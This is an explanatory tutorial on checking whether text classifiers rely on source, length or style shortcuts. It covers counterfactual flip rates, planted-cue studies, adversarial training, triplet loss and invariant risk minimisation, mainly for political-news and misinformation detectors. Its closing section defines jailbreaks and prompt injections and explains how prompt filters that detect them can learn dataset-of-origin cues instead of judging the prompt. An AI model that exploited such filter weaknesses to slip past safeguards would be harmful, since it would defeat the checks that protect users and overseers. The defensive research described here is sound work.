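After cleaning and length-matching the data, a developer still has to check whether the trained classifier uses source, length or format cues. The most direct way is to edit a text and see whether the verdict changes. If the original and edited versions differ only in the property of interest, they form a counterfactual pair, and the developer can attribute any change of verdict to that property.

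### Two designs

A developer can test a classifier by changing a cue while leaving the content the same, for example by adding "(Reuters)" to a false article, a trigger word to a harmless prompt or an apology to a dangerous answer. The verdict should stay the same. The developer can also keep the cue and change the content so that the verdict should change, for example by altering a fact in a Reuters report to make it false.

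A classifier needs to pass both tests, because it could get a perfect score on the first by labeling every article real and pass the second by reversing its label after any edit.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, used the first design on four language models. The models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on political, social and health topics, first with no author named and then with nine descriptions of the author. Average agreement was above 90% with no author named. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it in all four models. Agreement fell most in Deepseek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, by 6 points overall and about 24 points in international politics. Deepseek Reasoner rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a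 person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China".

The second design often shows that a model is not sensitive enough to content. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a language model to write pairs of responses, one meant to satisfy a given criterion and one meant to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the judge's verdict changed in the right direction in only 38%, changed in the wrong direction in 18%, and stayed the same in 44%. The last figure comes from the published counts; the paper's text gives 39.6%. *NumPert* (2025) tests fact-checking in the same way by editing the numbers in claims. Some kinds of edit lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 76% to 25% or less, while others raised it.

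### Calculating a flip rate

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the verdict changes. For *n* texts *xᵢ* with edited versions *xᵢ′*, it is

FR = (1/*n*) × Σ **1**[*f*(*xᵢ*) ≠ *f*(*xᵢ′*)]

where **1**[…] is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they agree. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) calculates it separately for each strength of edit, which keeps heavy rewrites apart from small changes.

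Some classifiers, especially language models that sample their answers, can give different answers for the same text. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) therefore reports how often a model's answer changes when the same question is repeated, alongside how often it changes when the answer options are reordered. Batch size can also affect the output. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), running identical inputs twice changed nothing, but processing them in batches of 32 instead of one at a time changed 62 of 32,640 token choices. The original and edited texts should therefore be run under the same conditions.

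Suppose a developer tests a news classifier on 1,000 articles and gets these results:

| Comparison | Verdicts that differ | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same article, run twice | 40 | 4% |
| Original and paraphrase | 70 | 7% |
| Original and version with another outlet's name | 90 | 9% |

Subtracting the repeat rate from the flip rate for the outlet name leaves 5 points. This slightly understates the effect, because random variation sometimes cancels a real change. If there are two labels and the random variation affects all articles equally, the corrected rate is

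(FR − *r*) / (1 − 2*r*) = (0.09 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 5.4%

where *r* is the repeat rate. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same text has *r* = 0 and needs no correction.

The paraphrases are a stricter comparison because they show how often the verdict changes after an edit that should not matter. The outlet name edit changed the verdict only 2 points more often than paraphrasing did. If the two edits changed the verdicts on entirely different articles, the standard error of this difference would be about 1.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

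In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that changing the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed a language model's answer 14.9% of the time, but paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time. They argue that every edit combines the intended change with incidental changes of wording, so the rate of changed answers should be compared with the rate for harmless edits of about the same size. When they made this comparison for an earlier medical study that had reported effects of gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. The method can still find real effects, since it clearly detected gender bias in classifying people's occupations from their biographies.

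The flip rate also misses smaller changes. If an edit lowers the probability of "real" from 0.95 to 0.85, the verdict stays the same even though the cue had an effect. Comparing the probabilities before and after the edit detects such changes, and Yang, Levy and colleagues found this comparison much more sensitive than the flip rate.

The direction of label changes matters as well as their number. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typos, slang and broken punctuation to 3,822 responses and asked four language models whether each response supported a stereotype-related choice. At a realistic level of noise, removing punctuation and capital letters changed 0.7% to 4.3% of verdicts, depending on the model. But across the noise types, changes from neutral to biased were up to 120 times as common as changes in the other direction. Huang and Zhang (2026), in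 *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, similarly point out that when models change an answer after a user objects, a single flip rate combines corrections with capitulations. A source test should likewise report how many false articles became "real" after the edit and how many real ones became "fake".

### Which cues to test

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) sorts shortcuts into three classes: the occurrence of particular words, writing style and the concepts a text discusses. An outlet's name is an occurrence cue and its house style is a style cue. The celebrity gossip that marked unreliable articles in FakeNewsNet might be a concept cue.

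They planted seven kinds of cue in public datasets. In the emotion data, for example, they added "honestly" to none of the neutral texts, a third of the amused ones, two-thirds of the joyful ones and all of the excited ones. They tested models on texts with the same pattern and on texts with the pattern reversed. The table gives BERT's accuracy on the emotion data for the first five cues and on beer reviews for the last two. The beer review task was to predict the rating for how the beer felt in the mouth.

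| Class | Planted cue | Same pattern | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The word "honestly" | 91.4% | 20.3% |
| Occurrence | One of 15 words and phrases like "honestly" | 91.0% | 50.2% |
| Occurrence | A country or a city | 91.5% | 33.7% |
| Style | Formal or casual | 89.1% | 30.2% |
| Style | Shakespeare or Hemingway | 73.7% | 18.7% |
| Concept | Whether the review also covers smell or appearance | 78.8% | 66.4% |
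| Concept | Opinion of the beer's smell | 91.2% | 69.5% |

These gaps overstate how much the cue reduces accuracy, because it helps the model on the first test and hurts it on the second. But they show that shortcuts can be fairly abstract. The countries and cities in the test never appeared in training, so BERT must have learned the two categories rather than a list of names. A classifier might similarly learn to recognise an unfamiliar local newspaper from the kind of name it has.

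Larger models were not reliably better at resisting shortcuts. When "honestly" was planted in Yelp reviews, F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.47 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but from 0.72 to 0.16 for the 13-billion-parameter version. Methods designed to resist shortcuts worked only for some cues. One method, A2R, selects relevant sentences before classifying a text. It almost completely ignored the country and city cue in Yelp, which had its own sentence, but its F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.13 when the cue was an author's style, which affects every sentence.

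### A test on which a length rule fails

The seven kinds of cue do not include length or layout. An earlier study, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *On Length Divergence Bias in Textual Matching Models*, had tested a length cue without editing any texts. The models had to decide whether two texts matched, for instance whether two questions asked the same thing. In all four datasets, pairs with very different lengths were less likely to match. The researchers measured the difference as

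|*L*₁ − *L*₂| / min(*L*₁, *L*₂)

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the numbers of words. For texts of 10 and 22 words, it is 1.2.

For the two sentence-pair datasets, they built the adversarial test sets as follows:

1. Sort the pairs by length difference and divide them into four groups.
2. Calculate the share of matching pairs in each group. For questions from the website Quora, the shares were 41%, 45%, 38% and 24%.
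3. Delete pairs at random until every group has the same share as the full test set, which was 37% for Quora.

A rule based on these groups then does no better than always answering "no match". For the two search datasets, the researchers dropped the group with the largest differences, which is a weaker control because it also changes the mix of queries.

The reported scores were lower in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in two of these, one measure fell and the other rose. Many of the drops were small. On the Quora questions, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 82.6% for BERT and from 70.2% to 68.7% for the weakest model. The models used length, but it accounted for little of their accuracy on this dataset.

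The researchers then trained a probe to predict which of six length ranges a text fell into. With ESIM, an older model, the probe's accuracy rose from 58% before training on the Quora questions to 66% afterwards, so the model encoded more information about length after training. With BERT, the probe already reached 73% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was slightly lower for two datasets and higher for the other two, which gives little support to the researchers' suggestion that pretraining helps BERT forget superficial information.

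Finally, they retrained the models on data balanced in the same way, a method they call adversarial training. BERT's accuracy on the Quora questions rose to 84.9% on the original test and 84.2% on the balanced one, and the gap between the tests narrowed from 0.9 to 0.6 points. Nearly all the other models also improved on the balanced tests.

The improvement on the original tests is harder to explain, because the length cue still worked there. One model's score on a search dataset more than doubled. Less reliance on length probably doesn't explain all of that gain, and the change in class balance may have helped.

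### Planting cues in misinformation data

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, ran a harsher test on 16 misinformation datasets. They had a language model rewrite the texts to add one of these cues:

- The general style of a machine rewrite.
- Positive or negative sentiment.
- A formal or informal tone.
- Simple or complex words.
- The apparent age or gender of the author.

In training, the cue always matched the label. For example, all the real texts might be positive and all the fake ones negative. The test reversed this pairing, so a detector that followed only the cue would score 0%.

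The researchers also tried to undo the damage with SMF, a framework in which a language model rewrites every text again before training and testing. Its three versions paraphrase the text, summarise its factual content or make its sentiment neutral. The table gives the average accuracy of a DeBERTa-based detector, which scored 80.2% on the original data.

| Planted cue | No second rewrite | Paraphrase | Factual summary | Neutral sentiment |
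|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine rewriting | 11.2% | 30.2% | 36.2% | 21.3% |
| Sentiment | 19.2% | 22.7% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| Tone | 6.7% | 52.5% | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Word choice | 6.4% | 56.9% | 33.6% | 41.5% |
| Author's age | 74.6% | 71.9% | 69.5% | 72.2% |
| Author's gender | 74.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% | 72.8% |

The first four cues almost completely replaced what the detector would otherwise have learned. The age and gender cues did little harm, but human annotators could hardly recognise them in the rewritten texts, so this result is weak evidence that a detector would ignore a clear sign of the author's identity.

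Wan and colleagues report a recovery of up to 838%, but that figure makes the improvement look larger than it is because the starting scores were so low. For the four damaging cues, DeBERTa's best result after a second rewrite was 56.9%, still 23 points below its original accuracy. The second rewrite also lowered scores by 1 to 5 points when the planted cue was too weak to matter. It seems useful as a partial repair for a badly contaminated dataset, but harder to justify as a routine step.

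Two language models that judged the texts without any training on these datasets were much less affected. Llama 3, for instance, fell from 58.8% to between 52.6% and 56.9%. The two models could not have learned the false pairing, but they were also not very good at the task.

A perfect pairing of cue and label is a worst case, so the researchers also looked for cues already present in the data. Without rewriting any texts, they selected training and test sets with opposite links between sentiment and label. On Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter, DeBERTa's accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 89.7% after training on a random sample of the same size. On some other datasets, the reversal made no difference.

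### Searching for cues automatically

All these tests start with a cue that a researcher has chosen. *UNMASK* automates the choice:

1. A language model reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as "the response has more than 300 words".
2. A second model checks the code, and software merges patterns that overlap.
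3. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely an association is to arise by chance, checks whether each pattern is linked to a label. The link must also appear in a separate part of the data.
4. The pipeline checks whether the classifier overuses the associated label on texts that have the pattern but a different correct label.
5. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern but keep the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another model checks the label.
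6. The pattern counts as used if removing it significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label, by more than 3 points on average.

In MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, the search narrowed 625 candidate cues to ten. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Both models used the length cue, and the probability of "neutral" fell by about 11 percentage points when the edit removed that cue.

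The strongest correlation in the data was between the label "contradiction" and pairs with a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second. The pipeline classed this pattern as unused by either model, but the models may well have used it. The average fall of 7 points was well above the threshold but not statistically significant, with only 27 edited pairs available.

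For film reviews, none of the 13 patterns tested, mostly lists of words such as "superb" or "terrible", had a significant effect. The edited reviews expressed the same opinion through other words, so the classifier evidently did not depend on the words in those lists.

The pipeline also searched RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected AI responses for testing models that score responses. It used an odds ratio to measure the link between each pattern and a response being preferred. If 60% of responses with a pattern were preferred, compared with 20% of those without it, the odds would be 1.5 and 0.25, and the ratio would be 6.

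| Part of the collection | Pattern | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Request for personal information, answered with a refusal phrase | Preferred | 161 |
| Safety | Words of apology | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred | 2.83 |

The researchers did not test any model on this collection, so these figures show only which cues a model could learn from it. Stock phrases were much stronger cues than length or layout. But refusing to reveal personal information is often the right response, so part of the largest ratio reflects legitimate content.

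The pipeline cannot distinguish shortcuts from legitimate evidence, so a person still has to decide which patterns are shortcuts. In CivilComments, for example, it listed insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" as spurious patterns, although they are good evidence that a comment is toxic.

The patterns can also help repair a classifier. Retraining BERT's last layer on comments balanced across nine patterns raised its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand.

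### Limits of edited tests

A classifier can pass every test and still rely on a cue that nobody tested for. Automated search covers more cues, but *UNMASK* can find only patterns that fit into a line of code, which excludes most cues of topic and house style. In one part of RewardBench2, none of 95 candidates passed the statistical tests, and the researchers could not tell whether the data had no surface cue or the search had missed one.

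An edit can also change the correct answer. A human reviewer checked 100 of *UNMASK*'s accepted edits and found that 94 kept the right label. Human judgements of Wan and colleagues' rewritten texts matched the original labels 91.2% of the time. Zhou, Tang and colleagues warn that rewriting might shift the rating of a lukewarm review. At these error rates, bad edits alone could explain a flip rate of a few per cent, so people should check the pairs in which the classifier's verdict changed.

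Even a correct edit may change more than one thing. *UNMASK* often removes several patterns from a text at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on each pattern's effect.

Training on edited texts can make the test useless. If one language model writes all the edits, a classifier can learn to recognise that model's wording and pass the test while still relying on the original cue. *UNMASK* kept its edited texts out of training for this reason. A developer who wants to train on edits can have a different model or a person write the test edits, and can also reserve some kinds of edit for testing.

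## Training a classifier to ignore the source

If a classifier still relies on source cues after cleaning, a developer can change the training so that learning those cues no longer helps it. In 2020, Baly and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on political news, and other researchers have since reused their data.

### Familiar and unfamiliar outlets

The collection has 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, covering 109 topics. AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of news, had labelled each article left, centre or right. Baly and colleagues deleted the names of authors and outlets. They set aside 1,200 test articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets, and trained classifiers on two versions of the remaining data. One version included other articles from those 12 outlets, and the other did not. The LSTM in the table is an older type of neural network that processes a text one word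 at a time.

| Classifier | Accuracy, familiar outlets | Accuracy, unfamiliar outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 41.67% | 41.67% |
| LSTM | 66.17% | 32.30% |
| BERT | 79.83% | 36.75% |

On unfamiliar outlets, both classifiers did worse than a program that always gives the most common label. The test articles were the same in both columns, so harder subjects cannot explain the drop. The version with familiar outlets had 17% more training articles, but that difference is far too small to explain a drop of 43 percentage points.

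Even with the names deleted, a BERT model trained to identify an article's outlet was right 80.12% of the time, compared with 10.21% for always guessing the most common outlet. Nearly all the articles share their outlet's leaning, so a classifier that recognised outlets this well could predict leaning with about 80% accuracy on familiar outlets without learning anything about politics.

### Adversarial training

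The first remedy, adversarial training, gives the classifier a second task that it should fail. It connects three parts:

- An encoder turns the article into a list of numbers, called its representation.
- A label predictor guesses the political leaning from the representation.
- An outlet predictor, the adversary, guesses the outlet from the same representation.

The encoder's training minimises

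*L_y* − λ*L_m*

where *L_y* is the label predictor's loss (its penalty for wrong answers), *L_m* is the outlet predictor's loss, and λ sets how much the second counts. The minus sign means that the encoder does better when the outlet predictor does worse. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The encoder produces representations for a batch of articles.
2. Both predictors make their guesses, and the software calculates the two losses.
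3. The software works backwards from each loss to find its gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change that loss.
4. Each predictor's weights move in the direction that lowers its own loss.
5. A gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the outlet predictor, multiplies the outlet gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder. The encoder's weights therefore move in a direction that lowers *L_y* and raises *L_m*.

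Suppose one encoder weight strengthens a feature that helps both predictors. Increasing the weight lowers *L_y* at a rate of 0.2 and *L_m* at a rate of 0.5, so the combined loss changes at a rate of −0.2 + 0.5λ. Training strengthens the feature at λ = 0, leaves it unchanged at λ = 0.4, and weakens it at λ = 0.7, even though the feature helps to predict the leaning. A high λ can therefore remove useful content along with house style. Baly and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 and got their best results at 0.7.

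Developers often raise λ gradually, since an untrained outlet predictor gives the encoder little useful guidance. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), a study of image models, uses a common schedule:

2 / (1 + e^(−10*p*)) − 1

where *p* is the share of training completed. The value is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. Gradient reversal is also in use for audio. *Investigation of generalization to unseen audio generation models* (2026) applies it to a model that scores how well a generated clip matches a text description, so that the score depends less on which system made the clip.

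### Triplet loss

The second remedy compares articles in threes, all on the same topic. One triplet might be:

- Anchor: a left-leaning article on immigration from outlet A.
- Positive: a left-leaning article on immigration from outlet B.
- Negative: a right-leaning article on immigration from outlet A.

The encoder should place the anchor closer to the positive than to the negative, so that articles group by politics instead of by outlet. The loss for a triplet is

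max(*D*(*a*, *p*) − *D*(*a*, *n*) + ε, 0)

where *D* is the distance between two representations, *a*, *p* and *n* are the anchor, positive and negative, and ε is the margin by which the positive has to be closer.

An encoder might place articles on a map, with house style on the horizontal axis and politics on the vertical one. Suppose the anchor is at (0, 0), the positive at (4, 0) and the negative at (0, 1). With a margin of 1, the loss is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. Training lowers the loss by shrinking differences in style and stretching differences in politics. Once the positive is at (1, 0) and the negative at (0, 2), the loss is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and the triplet has no further effect on training.

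Baly and colleagues trained the encoder on 35,017 triplets, then fine-tuned it on the political labels as usual. Every triplet needs two articles from the same outlet with different leanings, so at least one of them must differ from the outlet's own label. The collection has only 1,080 such articles, so each appeared in at least 32 triplets on average. The method probably works because of these articles, since guessing from the outlet would mislabel them. But relying on so few is risky. If many of them were guest columns, for instance, the encoder might learn to separate columns from news reports.

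### What the two methods gained

| Training | LSTM, unfamiliar outlets | BERT, unfamiliar outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.30% | 36.75% |
| Adversarial | 40.57% | 46.22% |
| Triplet loss | 46.42% | 51.41% |

Both methods helped both classifiers, and the triplet loss helped more. The best result is still less than 10 points above what a classifier would get by always predicting the most common label.

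The mistakes also became less severe. Baly and colleagues report an average error that counts left and right as two steps apart and the centre as one step from each. Together with the accuracy figures, this average implies that BERT confused left with right in about 27% of articles after ordinary training, 5% after adversarial training and 2% with the triplet loss. These estimates are rough, since one of the published averages is impossibly low for the accuracy reported with it. The improvement could also mean that the classifiers answered "centre" more often.

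Each result comes from a single training run and a single set of 12 test outlets. In *Disentangling Structure and Style*, Hong, Cho and colleagues (2023) rebalanced the collection, trained BERT 20 times and tested it on two different sets of 12 unfamiliar outlets. Its average F1 over the three classes was 0.42 on one set and 0.51 on the other, while repeated runs typically varied by only about 0.01. Chance variation between training runs is therefore unlikely to explain the two methods' gains of 8 and 13 points of F1 for BERT. The choice of outlets is a bigger concern, because it can change a score by as much as adversarial training did.

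Hong and colleagues also proposed a model that needs no outlet labels and instead weighs how each sentence relates to the headline. It scored 0.48 and 0.52 on the two sets, roughly halving the gap.

They warn that the published data files differ from the original description. By their count, 599 of the 1,300 articles in the published test set are right-leaning. A classifier that always answered "right" would be 46.1% accurate on those files, about the same as the 2020 figure for adversarial training, so new results on them need a new baseline.

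### Why a defeated adversary proves little

Even when adversarial training leaves the outlet predictor doing no better than guessing, the representation may still contain the source. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found this problem when removing race from tweet representations in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained an LSTM to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, which had been inferred from location and wording. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, to predict race from the representations. The new classifier did better than the 50% expected from guessing.

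| Classifier predicting race | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained directly on the tweets | 83.9% |
| New classifier, after ordinary sentiment training | 64.5% |
| Adversary, during adversarial training | 49.0% |
| New classifier, after adversarial training | 56.0% |
| The same test on tweets the encoder had not seen | 59.7% |

Adversarial training removed much of the information, but the adversary's score made it look as if all of it was gone. One likely reason is that the encoder and the adversary train together. The encoder only has to make the current adversary fail, which it can do by rearranging the information instead of deleting it. A new classifier trained after the encoder stops changing can learn the new arrangement. In an extreme case, the adversary would be wrong nearly every time, and reversing its answers would reveal the attribute.

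Rare words may also have helped classifiers recover information the encoder was meant to hide. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten new classifiers and found that the tweets nearly all of them got right contained rarer words than the tweets they disagreed on. Perhaps the encoder had seen those words too rarely to learn to hide what they revealed. A phrase that an outlet uses only occasionally could reveal the source for the same reason.

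Stronger adversaries did not reliably solve the problem. Raising λ from 1 to 3 increased the new classifier's accuracy to 60.2%, and at λ = 5 the model failed to learn sentiment. Using five adversaries reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the main task. Elazar and Goldberg recommend always checking for leakage with a separately trained classifier, preferably on unseen data.

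With news, the check needs care because the correct label, an article's political leaning, can also narrow down its outlet. Suppose there are 60 equally common outlets, 20 for each leaning, and each prints articles of only one leaning. A representation containing only the leaning would still raise the chance of naming the outlet from 1 in 60 to 1 in 20. A fairer test is whether a new classifier can tell left-leaning outlets from one another, and likewise for the centre and the right.

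A classifier that passes that test could still fail on new outlets, whose style may differ from anything in training. The gains on news also do not extend to every task. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that adversarial training and six other remedies failed to close a similar gap for prompt filters.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has no adversary. It needs training data divided into environments, which are groups of texts in which the shortcut predicts the label to different degrees. They might be different periods or different sets of publishers. The aim is a predictor that is optimal in every environment at once. Finding one exactly is impractical, so developers usually minimise an approximation:

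Σ [*R_e* + λ × (slope of *R_e* at *w* = 1)²]

The sum runs over the environments. *R_e* is the average loss in environment *e*, and *w* is a hypothetical multiplier applied to all the classifier's scores. If a multiplier slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in some environment, the classifier is not optimal there and incurs a penalty. The coefficient λ sets the size of that penalty.

Suppose a cue gives the right label for 70% of texts in one environment and 90% in another, while the content gives the right label for 80% in both. Over all the texts, the cue and the content are each right 80% of the time, so ordinary training does not favor the content. A classifier that relied on the cue with 80% confidence would be overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. The slopes would be about +0.14 and −0.14, and with λ = 100 the penalty would add about 3.8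 to a total loss of 1.0. A classifier that relied on the content with 80% confidence would have the same loss and no penalty.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: sorting news by topic, telling romances from thrillers by their plot descriptions, and predicting whether readers would find a book review helpful. In most of the experiments, the shortcut matched the label for 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, then pointed to the wrong label for every test example.

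| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | IRM | Accuracy lost while the shortcut still held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | Article length | 75.6% | 83.6% | 4.5 points |
| Film genre | Description length | 20.9% | 70.1% | 7.8 points |
| Helpful review | Star rating | 54.4% | 72.1% | 5.5 points |
| News topic | Planted words | 41.7% | 79.8% | 4.1 points |
| Film genre | Planted words | 14.7% | 72.8% | 2.2 points |
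| Helpful review | Planted words | 11.7% | 67.2% | 5.6 points |

In the film test, most romances in the training data were long and most thrillers were short, but the final test data had only short romances and long thrillers. IRM overcame most of the effect of this length cue without discarding texts, which length matching requires. Length did less harm in the news test, probably because an article's vocabulary indicates its topic so reliably that the classifier gained little from other cues.

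Three further tests used a hidden factor that influenced both the label and the planted words. IRM also did better in these, by 7 to 46 points, but that result is less reliable. In the runs the researchers used to choose λ, ordinary training beat IRM for this kind of shortcut on every dataset and at every level of label noise, although the researchers write that IRM consistently won. They also chose λ by measuring the model's accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed, and a developer would rarely have such data.

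The planted-word results in the table depend partly on deliberate errors in the training labels, which made the content a less reliable cue. Without those errors, IRM with the chosen penalty was 73.3% accurate on news topics, compared with 80.7% for ordinary training.

### Cues that carry meaning

Grunenwald and colleagues next tested cues closer to those in real data. They trained classifiers on short biographies to distinguish between two professions, one mostly male and one mostly female, then tested them on people whose gender was less common in their profession. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% with ordinary training to 79% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are very similar, it rose only from 8% to 47%, which is still worse than guessing.

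The film reviews in which Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names were harder. A misleading name lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 18.6 points on average. A light penalty reduced this drop to 14.6 points and slightly improved overall accuracy. A heavy penalty reduced it to 4.9 points, but overall accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.4%.

The 4.9-point average drop understates how much the classifier still responded to the names. With the heavy penalty, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 14.8 points on negative reviews and raised it by 5.1 points on positive ones, so the two effects partly cancelled in the average.

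### When no predictor is optimal everywhere

IRM can detect a shortcut only if its strength varies between environments, because otherwise the method cannot distinguish it from content. Grunenwald and colleagues found that small differences were often enough, though larger ones helped more. IRM also has trouble when the real relation between content and label varies, because then there is no stable predictor to find.

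The direction of cause and effect also affects what stays stable across environments. In a causal task, the text determines the label, as when a review is helpful because of what it contains. The link from text to label can stay the same even if one environment has many more helpful reviews than another. In an anti-causal task, the label shapes the text, as when a film's genre determines how someone describes the plot. The typical wording of each class may then be stable, but the probability of a class given the wording also depends on how common that class is.

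If a phrase appears in 40% of fake articles and 10% of genuine ones, an article containing it has an 80% chance of being fake when half of all articles are fake, but only a 31% chance when a tenth are. The phrase is equally typical of fake articles in both cases, but no fixed probability is right for both, so IRM would penalise a classifier for using it. The film-genre test avoided this problem because Grunenwald and colleagues kept the classes balanced.

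Single outlets are a poor choice of environment for political news. At an outlet that prints only left-leaning articles, the best classifier always outputs "left". Unless the content fully determines the label, no classifier can be optimal both there and at a right-leaning outlet. A developer would have to group outlets so that every environment had the same mix of labels but a different relationship between style and label.

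Such groups may be hard to find. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier studies in which IRM had little or no advantage when the environments were natural divisions of the data, such as genres. They built their own environments around a known shortcut and trained only one layer on top of a frozen language model. It is still unclear whether IRM helps as much when a developer fine-tunes the whole model.

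### The case for using the outlet

An outlet's record is evidence about what it prints, though all these methods assume that the source is a distraction. Baly and colleagues used this evidence themselves. They collected the Twitter profiles of up to 1,000 followers of each outlet, converted the followers' self-descriptions into numbers, and gave the classifier the average as a separate input.

| Input | BERT accuracy, unfamiliar outlets |
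|---|---|
| Article, ordinary training | 36.75% |
| Article, triplet loss | 51.41% |
| Followers' profiles only | 62.69% |
| Profiles and article, ordinary training | 63.12% |
| Profiles and article, triplet loss | 72.00% |

The profiles alone did better than any classifier that used only the article. A description of an outlet's audience, unlike a memorised house style, can help with outlets that were not in the training data. Adding the article to the profiles gained almost nothing after ordinary training but about 9 points after triplet training, so removing the source from the text representation was useful even though the profiles then gave the classifier information about the source. However, adding the outlet's Wikipedia page to the triplet-trained classifier lowered its accuracy slightly, to 49.75%.

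Language models can already recognise many outlets by name. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025) used GPT-4o to label news articles and YouTube videos as liberal, neutral or conservative. The AllSides articles came from the same source as the 2020 collection, and experts at Ad Fontes, another rating organisation, had labelled the second set. The last two columns show results for prompts with 12 labelled examples.

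| Data | Title | Outlet | Title and outlet | Title, with examples | Title and outlet, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides articles | 50% | 88% | 74% | 55% | 87% |
| Ad Fontes articles | 69% | 80% | 78% | 74% | 87% |
| YouTube videos | 64% | 63% | 64% | 69% | 74% |

On the AllSides articles, GPT-4o did best when given only the outlet's name. This is better evidence that the labels closely follow the outlets than that GPT-4o can judge an article.

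Adding the outlet's name also changed the labels of items with no political content. GPT-4o labeled a Fox News video about the yule log, a Christmas tradition, as neutral, but changed the label to conservative when given the channel's name. Its label for a roundup of headlines from Democracy Now! changed from neutral to liberal.

Such changes often counted as improvements when measured against the dataset's labels. The YouTube labels came from the politics of the Twitter users who shared the videos, so a video about a yule log could be labeled "conservative" if conservatives shared it. The channel is legitimate evidence if the label is meant to describe a video's audience, but the change is an error if the label is meant to describe what the video expresses.

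### When each side is right

Labels that describe the text but usually match the outlet are harder cases. If 97% of an outlet's articles are left-leaning and 3% are right-leaning, the odds that any one of them is left-leaning are about 32 to 1. If an article's wording is ten times as likely in a right-leaning article as in a left-leaning one, the odds are still about 3 to 1 in favour of "left". "Left" is therefore the best guess, and over many articles a classifier that uses the outlet in this way will make fewer errors than one that ignores it. But it will mislabel every right-leaning article from that outlet unless the wording favours "right" by more than about 32 to 1.

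Haroon and colleagues looked at a few items whose labels differed from their source's leaning. For 21 videos from conservative channels that were labeled neutral or liberal, GPT-4o was right 45% of the time when given only the title and never right when also given the channel. For items from liberal sources, adding the channel or outlet to the title raised accuracy, from 63% to 66% on 40 neutral or conservative videos and from 58% to 70% on 38 such articles from Ad Fontes.

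A similar test on 98 AllSides articles from supposedly liberal outlets is uninformative. The outlet's name alone produced the right label for every article, so GPT-4o and the dataset probably rated those outlets differently from the chart the researchers used to select the articles.

A classifier should use the outlet as evidence when the goal is an accurate overall measure, such as the political balance of everything a person reads in a month. Errors on articles that are unusual for their outlet matter little in that case, provided the outlets' leanings stay fairly stable. The classifier should ignore the outlet when the goal is to find those unusual articles, such as propaganda narratives on mainstream sites, or when a wrong label would penalise an accurate report for its publisher's reputation. Knowing the outlet doesn't help with a new site with no record, and an outlet's style is weaker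 evidence than its verified name because other sites can imitate the style.

A developer who uses the outlet can give it to the classifier as a separate input, then easily measure its influence by removing it and seeing which verdicts change. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the harm from relying on the outlet. At the collection's average rate, only about 37 of the 1,200 test articles in the 2020 study would differ from their outlet's leaning, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and lose only 3 percentage points of accuracy.

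## Filters on prompts and the datasets behind them

A prompt filter is a classifier that checks the text an AI system receives from users or outside documents. It is meant to flag requests for harmful material, jailbreaks (wording meant to get a model to ignore its safety training) and prompt injections (instructions planted in text, such as an email, that the system is supposed to read but not obey). No single dataset covers all of these, so developers combine many. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, pools 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources with 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14.

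The dataset a prompt came from works as a source cue, much like the outlet of a news article. Datasets of attacks often contain only attacks, and datasets of office emails or ordinary questions contain only harmless text. A filter that recognises the dataset can therefore get the label right without judging the prompt.

Fomin studied this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two very similar datasets for most tests. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six contained only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both. Going by the published counts, a program that gave every prompt its dataset's most common label would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 53% if it labeled every prompt harmless.

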